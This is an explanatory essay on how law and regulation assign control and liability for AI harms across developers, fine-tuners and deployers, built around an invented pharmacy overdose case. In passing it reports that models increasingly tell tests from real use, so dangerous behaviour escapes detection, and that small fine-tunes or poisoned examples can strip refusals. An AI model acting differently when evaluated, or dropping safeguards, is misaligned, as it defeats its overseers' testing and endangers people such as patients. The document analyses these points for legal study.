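# Measuring control over risk across developers, fine-tuners and deployers of AI models

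## The parties, the layers of an AI system and the meaning of control

An AI product usually combines the work of several organisations, even if it looks like one thing to the customer. One company trains a model, a second may retrain it for a particular trade, and a third builds it into a service, writes its instructions and connects it to other software. When the product causes harm, courts, regulators and insurers have to decide who should pay, and much of the argument is about how much control each organisation had over the risk. Measuring that control means looking for facts such as who could alter the model, who received its records and who switched off a safeguard.

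The developer trains the base model, which others adapt or build on. A fine-tuner changes a base model by training it further. A deployer uses a model in a product or business. One firm can fill all three roles, and statutes define the roles differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) adds the user and, at the end of the chain, the recipient, who experiences the system's action but has no part in producing it. The paper finds that no single party controls the whole chain. Developers know their model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and users, who know their own purposes, may not know the weaknesses.

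AI supply chains also differ in how companies divide the work. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) distinguishes systems that a firm builds in-house, systems that rely on another company's model, and systems that a supplier builds or fine-tunes for a customer.

### From training to daily use

Training sets the weights, the numbers inside a model that determine how it responds. The developer first trains the model on a very large body of data. A further stage, post-training, makes the model more likely to follow instructions, refuse some requests and add warnings when it answers others. Every later party builds on the resulting model. Some risks are also best addressed in the model itself. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that a developer can limit the reproduction of sensitive training data more reliably in the model than the makers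 of many separate products can in each product.

The developer then chooses how to let others use the model. This choice determines who can change the model's behaviour later, but does not itself change that behaviour. Through an API (application programming interface), customers send requests over the internet to a model whose weights stay on machines controlled by the developer or a cloud company. The developer can replace the model, examine the traffic if its terms allow, and close accounts. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with a copy can run and alter the model, and the developer has no reliable way to recall the copy or monitor what it does.

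Fine-tuning alters the weights again, usually with a much smaller set of examples. It can make a model better at a task such as drafting contracts, but it can also create or amplify risk. According to Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, this can happen when the downstream party improves the model's capabilities or compromises its safety features. The fine-tuner does not always work alone. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes a joint process in which the upstream company supplies the base model and computing power, while the downstream firm supplies data and expertise. In that arrangement, the fine-tuner picks the examples, but the company that runs the training may have been able to inspect them.

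The remaining steps do not change the weights. The deployer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions (such as "always ask for the patient's age") that the user usually does not see. These instructions can set the model's task, tone and limits. The deployer also decides on tool grants, which are permissions for the model to act through other software, such as by sending payments or running code. With a tool grant, an error in the model's output can lead to a harmful action. Tool grants matter most for agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps, because the user sets the goal and the system picks the means, as Reed and colleagues explain.

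The harness is the software around the model that manages its prompts, tools, memory and checks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a loop in which the harness builds a prompt, calls the model, processes the answer, runs any outside tool and repeats, with no person guiding each step. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and counts everything outside the model as harness, including the system prompt and the choice of which model handles which subtask. A harness can come from the deployer, an outside vendor or the developer. Anthropic's documentation for its programming product, cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

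How much of an agent's conduct comes from the model and how much from the harness is debatable. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists what the harness controls: what the model sees, which tools it may call, when checks run and when the work may stop. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* goes further and claims that the harness, rather than the model, determines how an agent acts, which seems too strong. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model does all the reasoning and the harness carries out the results, so a harness that permits both a right order and a wrong one leaves the choice to the model.

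Monitoring is the last layer. The harness can log each step, and the deployer can require a person to approve certain actions in advance. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) says that permission tiers and similar mechanisms make a model's actions "bounded, observable, and revisable". Monitoring can reduce the number of errors that reach people, though it doesn't make the model less likely to err.

Either a cautious model or a strict approval step may be enough to prevent damage even if the other is lax, so nobody can judge the danger of the whole system from one layer. Reed and colleagues give such interactions as one reason why a firm may not know the risks in a system it uses. The others are that suppliers keep knowledge to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and that a supplier may not realise it has created a risk. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability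 horizon", taken from earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues, for a related limit, which is that a party can see little of the chain beyond the firms it has contracts with.

### Three abilities

Control over risk is the practical ability to make a given harm more or less likely by changing, watching or stopping the system. Safety engineers have long used a similar idea. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), writing about safety management in fields such as nuclear power, argue that successful control requires four conditions: a model of the system, observability, controllability and a preference function, which is roughly a ranking of outcomes from better to worse. Observability and controllability depend on a party's access to the system. The other two conditions concern what a party understands and wants, so they fit more naturally under foreseeability and fault. Stopping a system is a form of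 controllability, but it belongs in a separate category because a party can often stop a system it cannot change.

The ability to change an AI system covers its weights, system prompt, tool permissions and checks. An edit history is good evidence of this ability. For example, the log of a system prompt may list which accounts could edit the text and which of them did.

The ability to see is access to information about the system's conduct while there is still time to use it. Here the main evidence is whether and when the party received records of the model's tool calls. Before release, this information comes from testing, which has become less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous behaviour can escape detection.

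A working mechanism that a party controls is the evidence that it can stop the system. Examples are an access key that the developer can revoke and an approval step required before any order is sent.

All three abilities come in degrees and can change over time. A developer has full power to change its model before publishing the weights, but almost none to change other people's copies afterwards. A statement that a party "had control" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the time and the harm.

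Timing also matters in the engineer Nancy Leveson's safety theory, as summarised in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. A controller acts on a process, receives feedback, and chooses its next action based on its understanding of the process. Accidents often occur when that understanding is wrong. Control can fail in four ways: the controller does not give a necessary command, gives an unsafe one, gives a safe one too early or too late, or ends an action too soon or continues it too long. On this view, a party that has a switch but does not use it is still part of the explanation of an accident, and a switch that takes effect a day late may be of very little use.

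### Control compared with cause, foresight, fault and contract

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four things people may mean when they ask who was "responsible" for an accident: who caused it, who had a role with tasks or duties, who is legally liable, and who is morally responsible. Control is usually a condition for some of these, but it is not the same as any of them. It also does not always coincide with the ideas that lawyers most often associate with it.

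Causation concerns what contributed to the harm. For Porter and colleagues, a party need only have been a cause, not the main one. If a publisher sold a developer medical texts for training, and an error in those texts led the model to give a dangerous answer two years later, the publisher would be a cause of the harm, even though it could not change or stop the model or see its answers.

Foreseeability concerns what a party could reasonably have expected. A developer that offers its model through an API can close any account, yet it may have no reason to think that one customer has connected the model to a hospital's infusion pumps. More generally, Gardhouse and colleagues say that developers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only within a particular combination of tools and surroundings. English law gives foreseeability some weight. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led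 body that explains how English law applies to new technology, issued a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, summarises the Taskforce's view that the developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable uses, whereas a careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. Reed and colleagues cite a stricter principle from the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, that accountability is coherent only where one party has both knowledge and control. If that is right, many AI harms will have no ideal defendant, because knowledge and control are held by different firms.

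Fault is a failure to behave as one should. A clinic might test its AI system each month and have a nurse read every letter the system drafts, yet still miss one very unusual error. Such a clinic has all three abilities and uses them with care, so it has control but is not at fault. Conversely, a manager who buys a system that nobody on the staff can inspect or halt lacks control but may be at fault for accepting that position.

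Contractual responsibility depends on what the parties agreed. According to Whittaker, contract will generally be the main basis on which firms in an AI supply chain allocate liability among themselves, and a small shop is free to sign terms that make it bear every loss from a model whose weights it cannot change. Gardhouse and colleagues report that software companies in the United States have sometimes shifted risk management onto end-users through contracts, and they warn of responsibility "decoupled from practical control". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of who holds each layer of a system. This scheme would counter the shift, because recording a downstream firm as the owner would not by itself make that firm responsible for layers it cannot control.

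That proposal is not always consistent with existing law. An English hospital trust owes its patients a duty that it cannot delegate, so, according to Whittaker, it cannot escape liability by arguing that a defect in an AI tool was the developer's fault.

### The basic legal terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from tort law, the rules for remedying harm caused by wrongful conduct. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains the American version. To prove negligence, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused an injury that the law recognises. Courts are less willing to hear negligence claims when the only loss is money.

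Strict liability applies no matter how careful the defendant was. Its best-known form is product liability, under which a commercial seller must pay if the product was defective when sold and the defect caused the injury. The "when sold" requirement will be hard to apply wherever a later party has retrained the model.

The burden of proof determines who must convince the court, and how firmly. In an ordinary American civil case, it falls mainly on the person suing. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *1.6 Burden of Proof*, describes the standard as "more probably true than not true". Suppose the evidence shows that exactly one of three firms introduced an error but gives no reason to suspect one more than another. The chance that any given firm introduced it is then one in three, so the claim may fail against all of them unless a special rule applies.

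Under the but-for test, a party's act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. American law also requires a sufficiently direct link between the act and the harm, which typically limits liability to injuries the defendant could reasonably anticipate. In England, an intervening act can also break the chain of causation. Slaughter and May, a law firm, reports the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse of an AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer or deployer should have prevented the misuse. In the taskforce's reported view, either could be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless that harm was unforeseeable.

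The but-for test can excuse both parties when two failures would each have been enough alone to cause the harm, since each party can say that the harm would have happened anyway. English judges may instead ask whether a party materially contributed to the damage. California juries ask whether the party's negligence was a "substantial factor", and the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025) instructs them that a defendant does not escape responsibility just because someone else's conduct was also a substantial factor.

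When several parties are liable for the same loss, joint and several liability lets the victim recover all of it from any one of them, who may then claim from the others. The Law Commission of Ontario gives the example of a $100,000 loss for which a court finds three defendants 70, 20 and 10 per cent responsible. The victim may collect all $100,000 from the second defendant, who must then pursue the first for $70,000 and the third for $10,000. If the other two are insolvent, the second bears the entire loss.

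Comparative fault divides responsibility by percentage. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207B. Strict Liability* (2009), jurors assign a share to each person on the verdict form, who may include someone absent from the case, and the shares must total 100%. Comparative fault can operate together with joint and several liability, as it does in Ontario, where the defendants' percentages determine what they owe one another but don't reduce what the victim can claim.

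### The pharmacy example

Consider an invented case.

1. A developer trains a base model and publishes its weights. The model has weak caution about drug doses: it often goes along with a request for a dangerously high dose and gives no warning.
2. A fine-tuner downloads the weights and trains the model further, so that it carries out business requests with fewer refusals and fewer questions. The training makes the model more compliant about doses as well.
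3. A pharmacy adopts the fine-tuned model, writes a system prompt for it and lets it place orders for medicines. At first a pharmacist reviews every order. Later the pharmacy removes that review.
4. A request comes in for a dose far above the safe level. The model places the order and no person checks it. The patient takes the medicine, suffers serious harm and sues all three companies.

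## What statutes count as control

All three companies in the pharmacy example could have made the overdose less likely, but at different times and by different means. Legislators in Europe and California have tried several ways of assigning legal responsibility based on such facts. The European rules depend mostly on who changed a product, who approved the change and who could have updated it. They give much less weight to monitoring or stopping a system.

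### Frontend and backend operators

The European attempt to tie liability for AI to control over risk goes back to 2019, when an expert group on liability and new technologies, convened by the European Commission, proposed strict liability for the "operator" of certain dangerous technologies. The group defined the operator as the person who controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from it. One system could have two operators. The frontend operator mainly decides on the use of the technology, while the backend operator continuously defines its features and provides essential support, such as updates. Strict liability would fall on whichever operator had more control over the risk. The group expected control to shift towards the backend operator as systems became more autonomous, because switching a machine on would then matter less than shaping the software that steers it.

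The European Parliament adopted both roles in a resolution of 20 October 2020, which asked the Commission to propose a regulation. Parliament's draft defined control as any action by an operator that influences how the system runs and therefore how much it exposes others to risk. The operators would have been jointly and severally liable to the victim. An operator that paid the victim could then have claimed a share from the other based on each one's degree of control. Neither the expert group nor Parliament gave a method for measuring those degrees.

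Under this scheme, the pharmacy would be a frontend operator, and a developer that served the model through an API would be a backend operator. A developer that only publishes weights fits neither role well, because it gives no continuing support. A victim would have had to pursue that developer under product liability law.

The resolution was not binding. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which dropped the operator scheme and would have made ordinary fault claims easier to prove, but it later withdrew the proposal. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, suggest that the withdrawal may have been hasty and say it leaves a significant gap, particularly in enforcement. The EU therefore has no general AI liability statute that divides a loss by degree of control.

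### Manufacturer's control in the Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states must write its rules into national law. By June 2026, Hungary had done so and nine other countries had published bills, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

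Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of non-professional data. The patient in the pharmacy example qualifies, but someone defamed by a chatbot has to rely on national tort law instead, as Hacker and Holweg point out.

Article 4(5) of the Directive defines "manufacturer's control" in two limbs. Under the first, a manufacturer has control if it integrates, connects or supplies a component, including a software update, or if it modifies the product. It also has control if it authorises or consents to a third party doing any of these things. Under the second limb, a manufacturer has control if it is able to supply software updates or upgrades, directly or through someone else, even if it has done nothing to the product since selling it.

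No "and" or "or" joins the two limbs of the definition, but they are almost certainly alternatives. Article 11 holds manufacturers liable for a missing safety update if supplying it was within their control. That rule would almost never apply if a claimant had to prove both limbs, because nobody performs or authorises an update that is never supplied.

The definition of manufacturer's control is narrower than practical control over risk, because it leaves out the ability to monitor or stop a product in use. A company that can read every tool call and close any account, but cannot alter or update the software, may have a good deal of practical power over a harm and still lack manufacturer's control.

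### Who is liable, and for how long

Article 8 of the Directive covers three relevant kinds of company. The first is the manufacturer of the defective product. The second is the manufacturer of a defective component that made the product defective, if the product's manufacturer integrated the component or consented to its integration. The third, which the law also treats as a manufacturer, is a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service.

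A modification is substantial if it meets the threshold in the relevant product safety rules. If those rules set no threshold, the test in Article 4(18) applies. Under that test, the modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also change the nature of the hazard, create a new hazard or raise the level of risk.

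The fine-tuner in the pharmacy example probably meets the second condition, since its training made the model more compliant about dangerous doses. The first condition depends on the developer's risk assessment, which the fine-tuner did not write. If that assessment had already considered that customers might train away the model's refusals, the change was foreseen and is not substantial under this test. Whether the same retraining makes a company a manufacturer under Article 8(2) could therefore depend on how thorough the original developer had been.

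Control also extends the period for which a manufacturer must answer for its product. Courts normally judge a product's safety as of the moment it reached the market. If the manufacturer kept control after that, they use the moment at which the product left its control. Several of the defences in Article 11 change accordingly:

- A manufacturer can ordinarily escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, from a related digital service, from the lack of a necessary safety update or from a substantial modification, provided that the source of the defect was within the manufacturer's control.
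- A manufacturer can argue that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant period includes the time during which the product stayed under its control, so research published after the launch may defeat the argument. Member states may drop this defence altogether. Inside Privacy reports that Finland's draft law leaves it out, while those of Germany, the Netherlands and several other countries keep it.
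- A component manufacturer can show that the defect comes from the design of the finished product, or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave it.
- A modifier can show that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect.

The last defence is easier to use for machines than for AI models. A garage that replaces a car's brakes can show that it never touched the steering. But fine-tuning may change weights throughout a network, and nobody can point to a separate part that makes the model cautious about drug doses. The fine-tuner in the example would struggle to use this defence because its training made the weakness worse, even though the weakness began with the developer.

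If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12 lets the victim hold them jointly and severally liable. Under Article 13, a company cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party's act contributed to the harm, although fault on the victim's side may reduce it. Article 14 lets the company that paid pursue the others under national law. Contract terms cannot limit what any of them owes the victim. A manufacturer that builds a small software maker's product into its own cannot seek repayment from that maker for a defect in the software if it waived that right by contract. According to Inside Privacy, the German and Slovak drafts omit this rule, in Germany's case because the government thinks ordinary contract law is enough.

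The Directive therefore uses control to settle who is liable and until when. It has no formula for the shares the companies owe one another, which Parliament's 2020 text would have based on degrees of control. Hacker and Holweg propose to use causation instead. If the unmodified model does not produce the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, only the modifier is liable. If it does, the original provider is liable, and if both contributed, they may be jointly and severally liable. The pharmacy example belongs in this last group, for which the proposal doesn't give percentages either.

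### An API model and released weights

Suppose first that the developer had kept its weights and served the model through an API. Recital 13, in the explanatory text before the Directive's articles, treats software as a product even if customers reach it over a network, so the Directive would still cover the model. The developer can replace the model at any time, so it satisfies the second limb for as long as the service runs. If an update in March makes the model less reliable about doses, the developer cannot defend itself by proving that the January version was safe. It may also be liable if it leaves a dangerous version running without a necessary safety update.

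It is less clear whose control counts once the model is part of another company's product. The definition refers to "the manufacturer of a product". If the product is the model, the manufacturer is the developer. A claimant could also argue that the product is the pharmacy's ordering system and the model is a component. Under the Directive, a business that develops a product for its own use is a manufacturer, so the pharmacy could be one. However, it is uncertain whether writing a system prompt and connecting an ordering tool amounts to developing a product. If it does, the pharmacy may have consented to every later change in the model by accepting terms of service that allow automatic updates. It would then be responsible for changes it never saw and could not have refused. If the pharmacy did not develop a product, it is only a user, and the patient has to sue it under national negligence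 law.

A developer that has published a model's weights can post a safer version, but it cannot make anyone install it. Read literally, the second limb requires only an ability to *supply* updates, which any developer that can upload a file has. On this reading, the developer's control lasts as long as the company does, although claims are subject to a general ten-year limit. A narrower reading would require some channel to the particular copy, such as an automatic update service. This fits better with Article 7, which presupposes that a product can leave its manufacturer's control, but the wording of the articles does not settle the point.

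The first limb is also awkward for published weights, because open licences usually permit modification. If that permission amounts to consent, the fine-tuner's changes fall within the developer's control. The fine-tuner would not become a manufacturer under Article 8(2), which covers only modifications outside that control, and the developer could be liable for retraining it knew nothing about. Recital 18 supports the opposite reading, at least for integration, since a manufacturer does not consent merely by making integration technically possible or failing to prohibit it. But an express licence to modify goes further than silence. Even if the developer has consented, the fine-tuner might still count as a manufacturer in its own right, because it develops and supplies a new model or puts its own name on one.

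Timing could also matter. A developer might first offer a model in the EU in 2025 and still be updating it in 2027. The Directive defines placing on the market as the *first* supply of a product, so it is debatable which updates create a new product subject to the new rules instead of the old ones.

### The exclusion for open-source software

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that publishes a model for other researchers would normally qualify for this exclusion. A company does not qualify just by charging nothing, because the Directive's definition of commercial supply includes supply "free of charge". The exclusion is harder to apply to a company that gives its weights away to sell cloud services or attract engineers, because the release has a commercial purpose.

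Some models with public weights may also fail to qualify as free and open-source software. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission takes the view that a licence does not qualify if it permits only research use or requires large firms to obtain an extra licence. The guidelines interpret the AI Act and do not apply to liability law, but a court might find the reasoning useful.

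If the exclusion protects the developer, the patient loses one defendant. The companies that built a commercial product on the free model stay liable for that product, including any defective component they chose to integrate.

### Becoming a provider under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main regulation of AI, imposes duties such as testing, documentation and risk management before any harm has happened. It does not govern compensation. Most of these duties fall on the "provider" of a system, and Article 25 determines when another company takes on that role. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on one, substantially modifies one that stays high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

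High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, and some AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. According to Hacker and Holweg, an employer that uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few job applicants immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has trained nothing and even if a person checks the result. The pharmacy would be in a similar position if its ordering agent fell into a high-risk category, for example under the rules on medical devices.

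Under the AI Act, the first provider stops being the provider of that specific system when one of these routes applies. Under the Product Liability Directive, by contrast, a modifier can become liable without releasing the original manufacturer. The amended Article 25 of the AI Act still requires the first provider to cooperate by supplying technical documentation, telling the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The first provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may therefore determine whether a downstream company receives the knowledge it needs to control the risk it has taken over.

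The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the postponement. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the European regulatory think tank CERRE, reported in June that the Commission's AI Office was also still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain.

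### One third of the training compute

The AI Act has imposed separate duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It does not specify when a fine-tuner becomes the provider of the modified model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced models). The guidelines use training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training, as an indicator of such a change. A fine-tuner becomes a provider if it uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

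The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. Suppose that the base model in the pharmacy example has 8 billion parameters (individual weights) and that the developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

One third of this is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The fine-tuner has 100,000 examples of about 1,000 tokens each and runs through them three times, which makes 3 × 10⁸ tokens:

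6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) = 1.44 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The fine-tuner would need almost 17,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. Since the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, the criterion here depends on whether the fine-tuner used 5 trillion tokens, a third as many as the developer.

A fine-tuner that cannot learn or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fallback threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model. The fallback is usually stricter than a third of the model's actual training compute, because most models enter each category by exceeding 10²⁵ or 10²³ FLOP. In the example, the fallback is about a seventh as high. A developer that keeps its training compute secret therefore makes its customers somewhat more likely to become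 providers, though the fine-tuner in the example would still use less than 1/2,000 of the fallback threshold.

The European Commission justifies the criterion on the grounds that companies can estimate compute fairly easily and that a relative threshold treats large and small models alike. It also argues that a change made with this much compute is likely to involve a lot of new data and to alter systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. A modifier that meets the criterion generally has to document only its own modification, but if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the heavier safety duties. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the criterion at present and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The guidelines are not binding and expressly do not apply to liability law.

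One footnote in the guidelines comes closer to describing practical control than the threshold does. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, it may be unclear which of them has modified it. The European Commission would decide case by case, and says that who controls the weights may be an important factor. The developer, which holds the weights and runs the training, could therefore count as the modifier even if the customer chose every training example.

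### Why compute is a poor measure of changed risk

Hacker and Holweg accept that a numerical threshold makes the law predictable, but they deny that a small fine-tune is safe. Even minimal training can cause emergent misalignment, a significant and unexpected change in a model's behaviour. A few poisoned examples, or training that removes refusals, can also do great harm with very little compute. The fine-tuner in the pharmacy example used one fifty-thousandth of the original compute and still made the model more willing to order a dangerous dose.

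The criterion also misses every change that involves no training. A deployer can rewrite the system prompt, connect a new database or give the model access to a payment system without using any training compute. The pharmacy also used none when it removed the pharmacist's review. This omission is defensible because the Commission's guidelines concern models, while prompts, tools and checks belong to the system built around a model. But if the system is not high-risk, Article 25 does not apply to it either, and a dangerous change to its prompts, tools or checks may not make anyone a provider.

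Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act is the relevant safety law for AI under Article 4(18) of the Product Liability Directive, so a company that becomes a new provider by modifying an AI product should also become a new manufacturer if it meets the other conditions of the Directive's Article 8(2). Companies would then face one concept of substantial modification instead of two. But the Act's definition was written for high-risk systems that have been through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, and general-purpose models undergo no such assessment. A court could reasonably find that the Act sets no threshold for these models and apply the Directive's own test, which depends on risk and doesn't mention compute. If courts instead accepted Hacker and Holweg's argument and also adopted the one-third compute criterion, very few fine-tuners would become manufacturers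 through Article 8(2).

### Measuring behaviour or scanning for consequences

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to measure directly how far a modified model's behaviour has moved from the original's. The study was written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The preferred method compares capability profiles. Evaluators score the original and modified models in four broad cognitive domains, then add up the absolute differences to get a distance. If the original scores 6, 5, 4 and 5 and the modified model scores 6, 5, 5 and 4, the distance is 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. A regulator could treat the modified model as new once the distance passes a set limit.

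The other method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions, using a statistic called CAPA (chance adjusted probability agreement). It corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right and give the same answer to 90% of the questions. If their answers were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and they would pick the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is roughly 65.3%. CAPA is then about 0.71, where 0 means no more agreement than between independent models and 1 means complete agreement.

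Either measure could detect a small fine-tune with large effects if the evaluators test for the right thing. The preferred method might well miss the change in the pharmacy example, because the fine-tuned model has the same medical knowledge as before and is only more likely to comply. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, and hence its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They leave measuring propensities to future work. Comparing individual answers could reveal the change if the questions were about drug doses, but the evaluators would first have to suspect that doses were the danger.

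The study sets no threshold for either measure, because its authors regard that as a policy choice. They also doubt that compute can be used as a proxy for behavioural change without supporting experiments. Some fine-tuning methods achieve the same result with far less compute than others, and removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one. They suggest testing the most common fine-tuning methods at different strengths and setting a proxy threshold only if the tests show that the proxy predicts behavioural change. Like the Commission's criterion, their framework excludes the harness. Better prompts, tool use and scaffolding (software that structures a model's work) do not count as modifications, even if they improve the model's performance on some tasks.

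Hacker and Holweg propose a "compute and consequence scanning" test that keeps the one-third criterion and adds a second. A modifier would become a provider if either it crosses the compute threshold or a structured review finds that the modification brings major risks. The review borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe they are, how often they occur and how easy they are to detect. They reject a stricter alternative, which would treat every fine-tune as substantial until comprehensive tests showed otherwise, because many smaller companies could not afford the testing.

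The hybrid test would probably catch the fine-tuner in the pharmacy example if its review considered medical customers. It can also apply to changes that use no compute. Writing a system prompt that orders a model to produce hate speech could make someone a provider, as could connecting a model to the files of a nuclear oversight agency. The test nevertheless sets a high bar for such cases. Under it, the builder of a maintenance assistant that retrieves outdated documents and so leads to worker injuries should normally face tort claims, not the duties of a model provider. The pharmacy's missing review is the same kind of mistake.

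The hybrid test creates uncertainty. Two careful companies could disagree about whether a risk is "major", and the company that carries out the scan also takes on new duties if it finds something. A compute threshold is easier for an outsider to check, but it measures the wrong thing in many cases. It may be most useful for quickly identifying very large modifications, without presuming that every modification below the threshold is harmless.

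### California's limit on the autonomy defence

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by an AI system. A defendant that developed, modified or used the system may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute covers developers, fine-tuners and deployers, and it sets no minimum amount of compute or degree of control.

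AB 316 does not by itself make developers, fine-tuners or deployers liable. The plaintiff still has to establish a claim under ordinary law, and defendants keep their other defences. They may bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. In the pharmacy example, the developer could not avoid liability by saying that the model placed the order on its own. It could still argue that it had no reason to expect a pharmacy to remove its pharmacist's review, and ask the jury to assign most of the fault to the pharmacy.

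In practice, the forbidden argument may be hard to distinguish from the permitted ones. "The model acted by itself" is not a defence, but "nobody could have foreseen that the model would do this" may be relevant evidence, and an engineer might offer the same test results to support both.

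## What courts have accepted as proof of control

Two years before AB 316 took effect, Air Canada lost a case in which it made an argument close to the one the statute forbids. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The chatbot's answer linked to another page of the site, which said they could not. Air Canada refused the reduction, and British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument, which it described as amounting to a claim that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) mistakenly attributes those words to the airline.

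The tribunal needed very little evidence of control because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it appears on a fixed page or in a chatbot's answer. The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so nobody examined who had built it, who could edit its answers or whether anyone had tested them. Unlike most of the rulings below, the decision was final and on the merits, but it does not bind other courts. It settled only what Air Canada owed its customer, so the airline could still have tried to recover the money from a software supplier if one had caused the error.

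### Google's AI Overviews

In LG München I (2026), the Munich Regional Court I looked more closely at what a company controls. The case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries Google displays alongside ordinary search results. Two related publishing companies complained about the summary shown for searches that combined a company name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested adding. The summary described the publisher as known for dubious practices and connected it with businesses to which the publishers said they had no links.

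The court granted most of the interim injunction the publishers sought. The judgment is dated 28 May 2026, although *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) gives the date as 12 June. At this stage the publishers only had to make their facts credible, which they did with emails that had the summaries attached and a printout of a results page. The ruling is not final, and Google has announced an appeal, according to the trade magazine Security Management.

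German law distinguishes a direct disturber, whose own conduct interferes with someone's rights, from an indirect one, who contributes to another person's interference. A search engine that lists other people's pages is usually an indirect disturber and has to act only once it learns of an obvious violation. Google wanted the same treatment for its summaries. The court treated it as a direct disturber, for several reasons:

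- The summary answered the search in its own words and with its own structure, including a list of the supposed scam's features and advice on what to do.
- It contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The source that it listed first, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publishers at all.
- Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google had influence over it and its algorithms.
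- Google could check a summary against the pages behind it without contacting the people who wrote them.

The court considered whether a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, but this made no difference because the publishers had complained on 2 February, first by email and then through Google's online form. A search eight days later produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Google also argued that users could follow the links and check for themselves. The court replied that a company remains liable for a false statement even if the reader could have disproved it. Otherwise the publishers would have had little protection, because they could not sue the people who wrote the linked pages for a claim they had never made.

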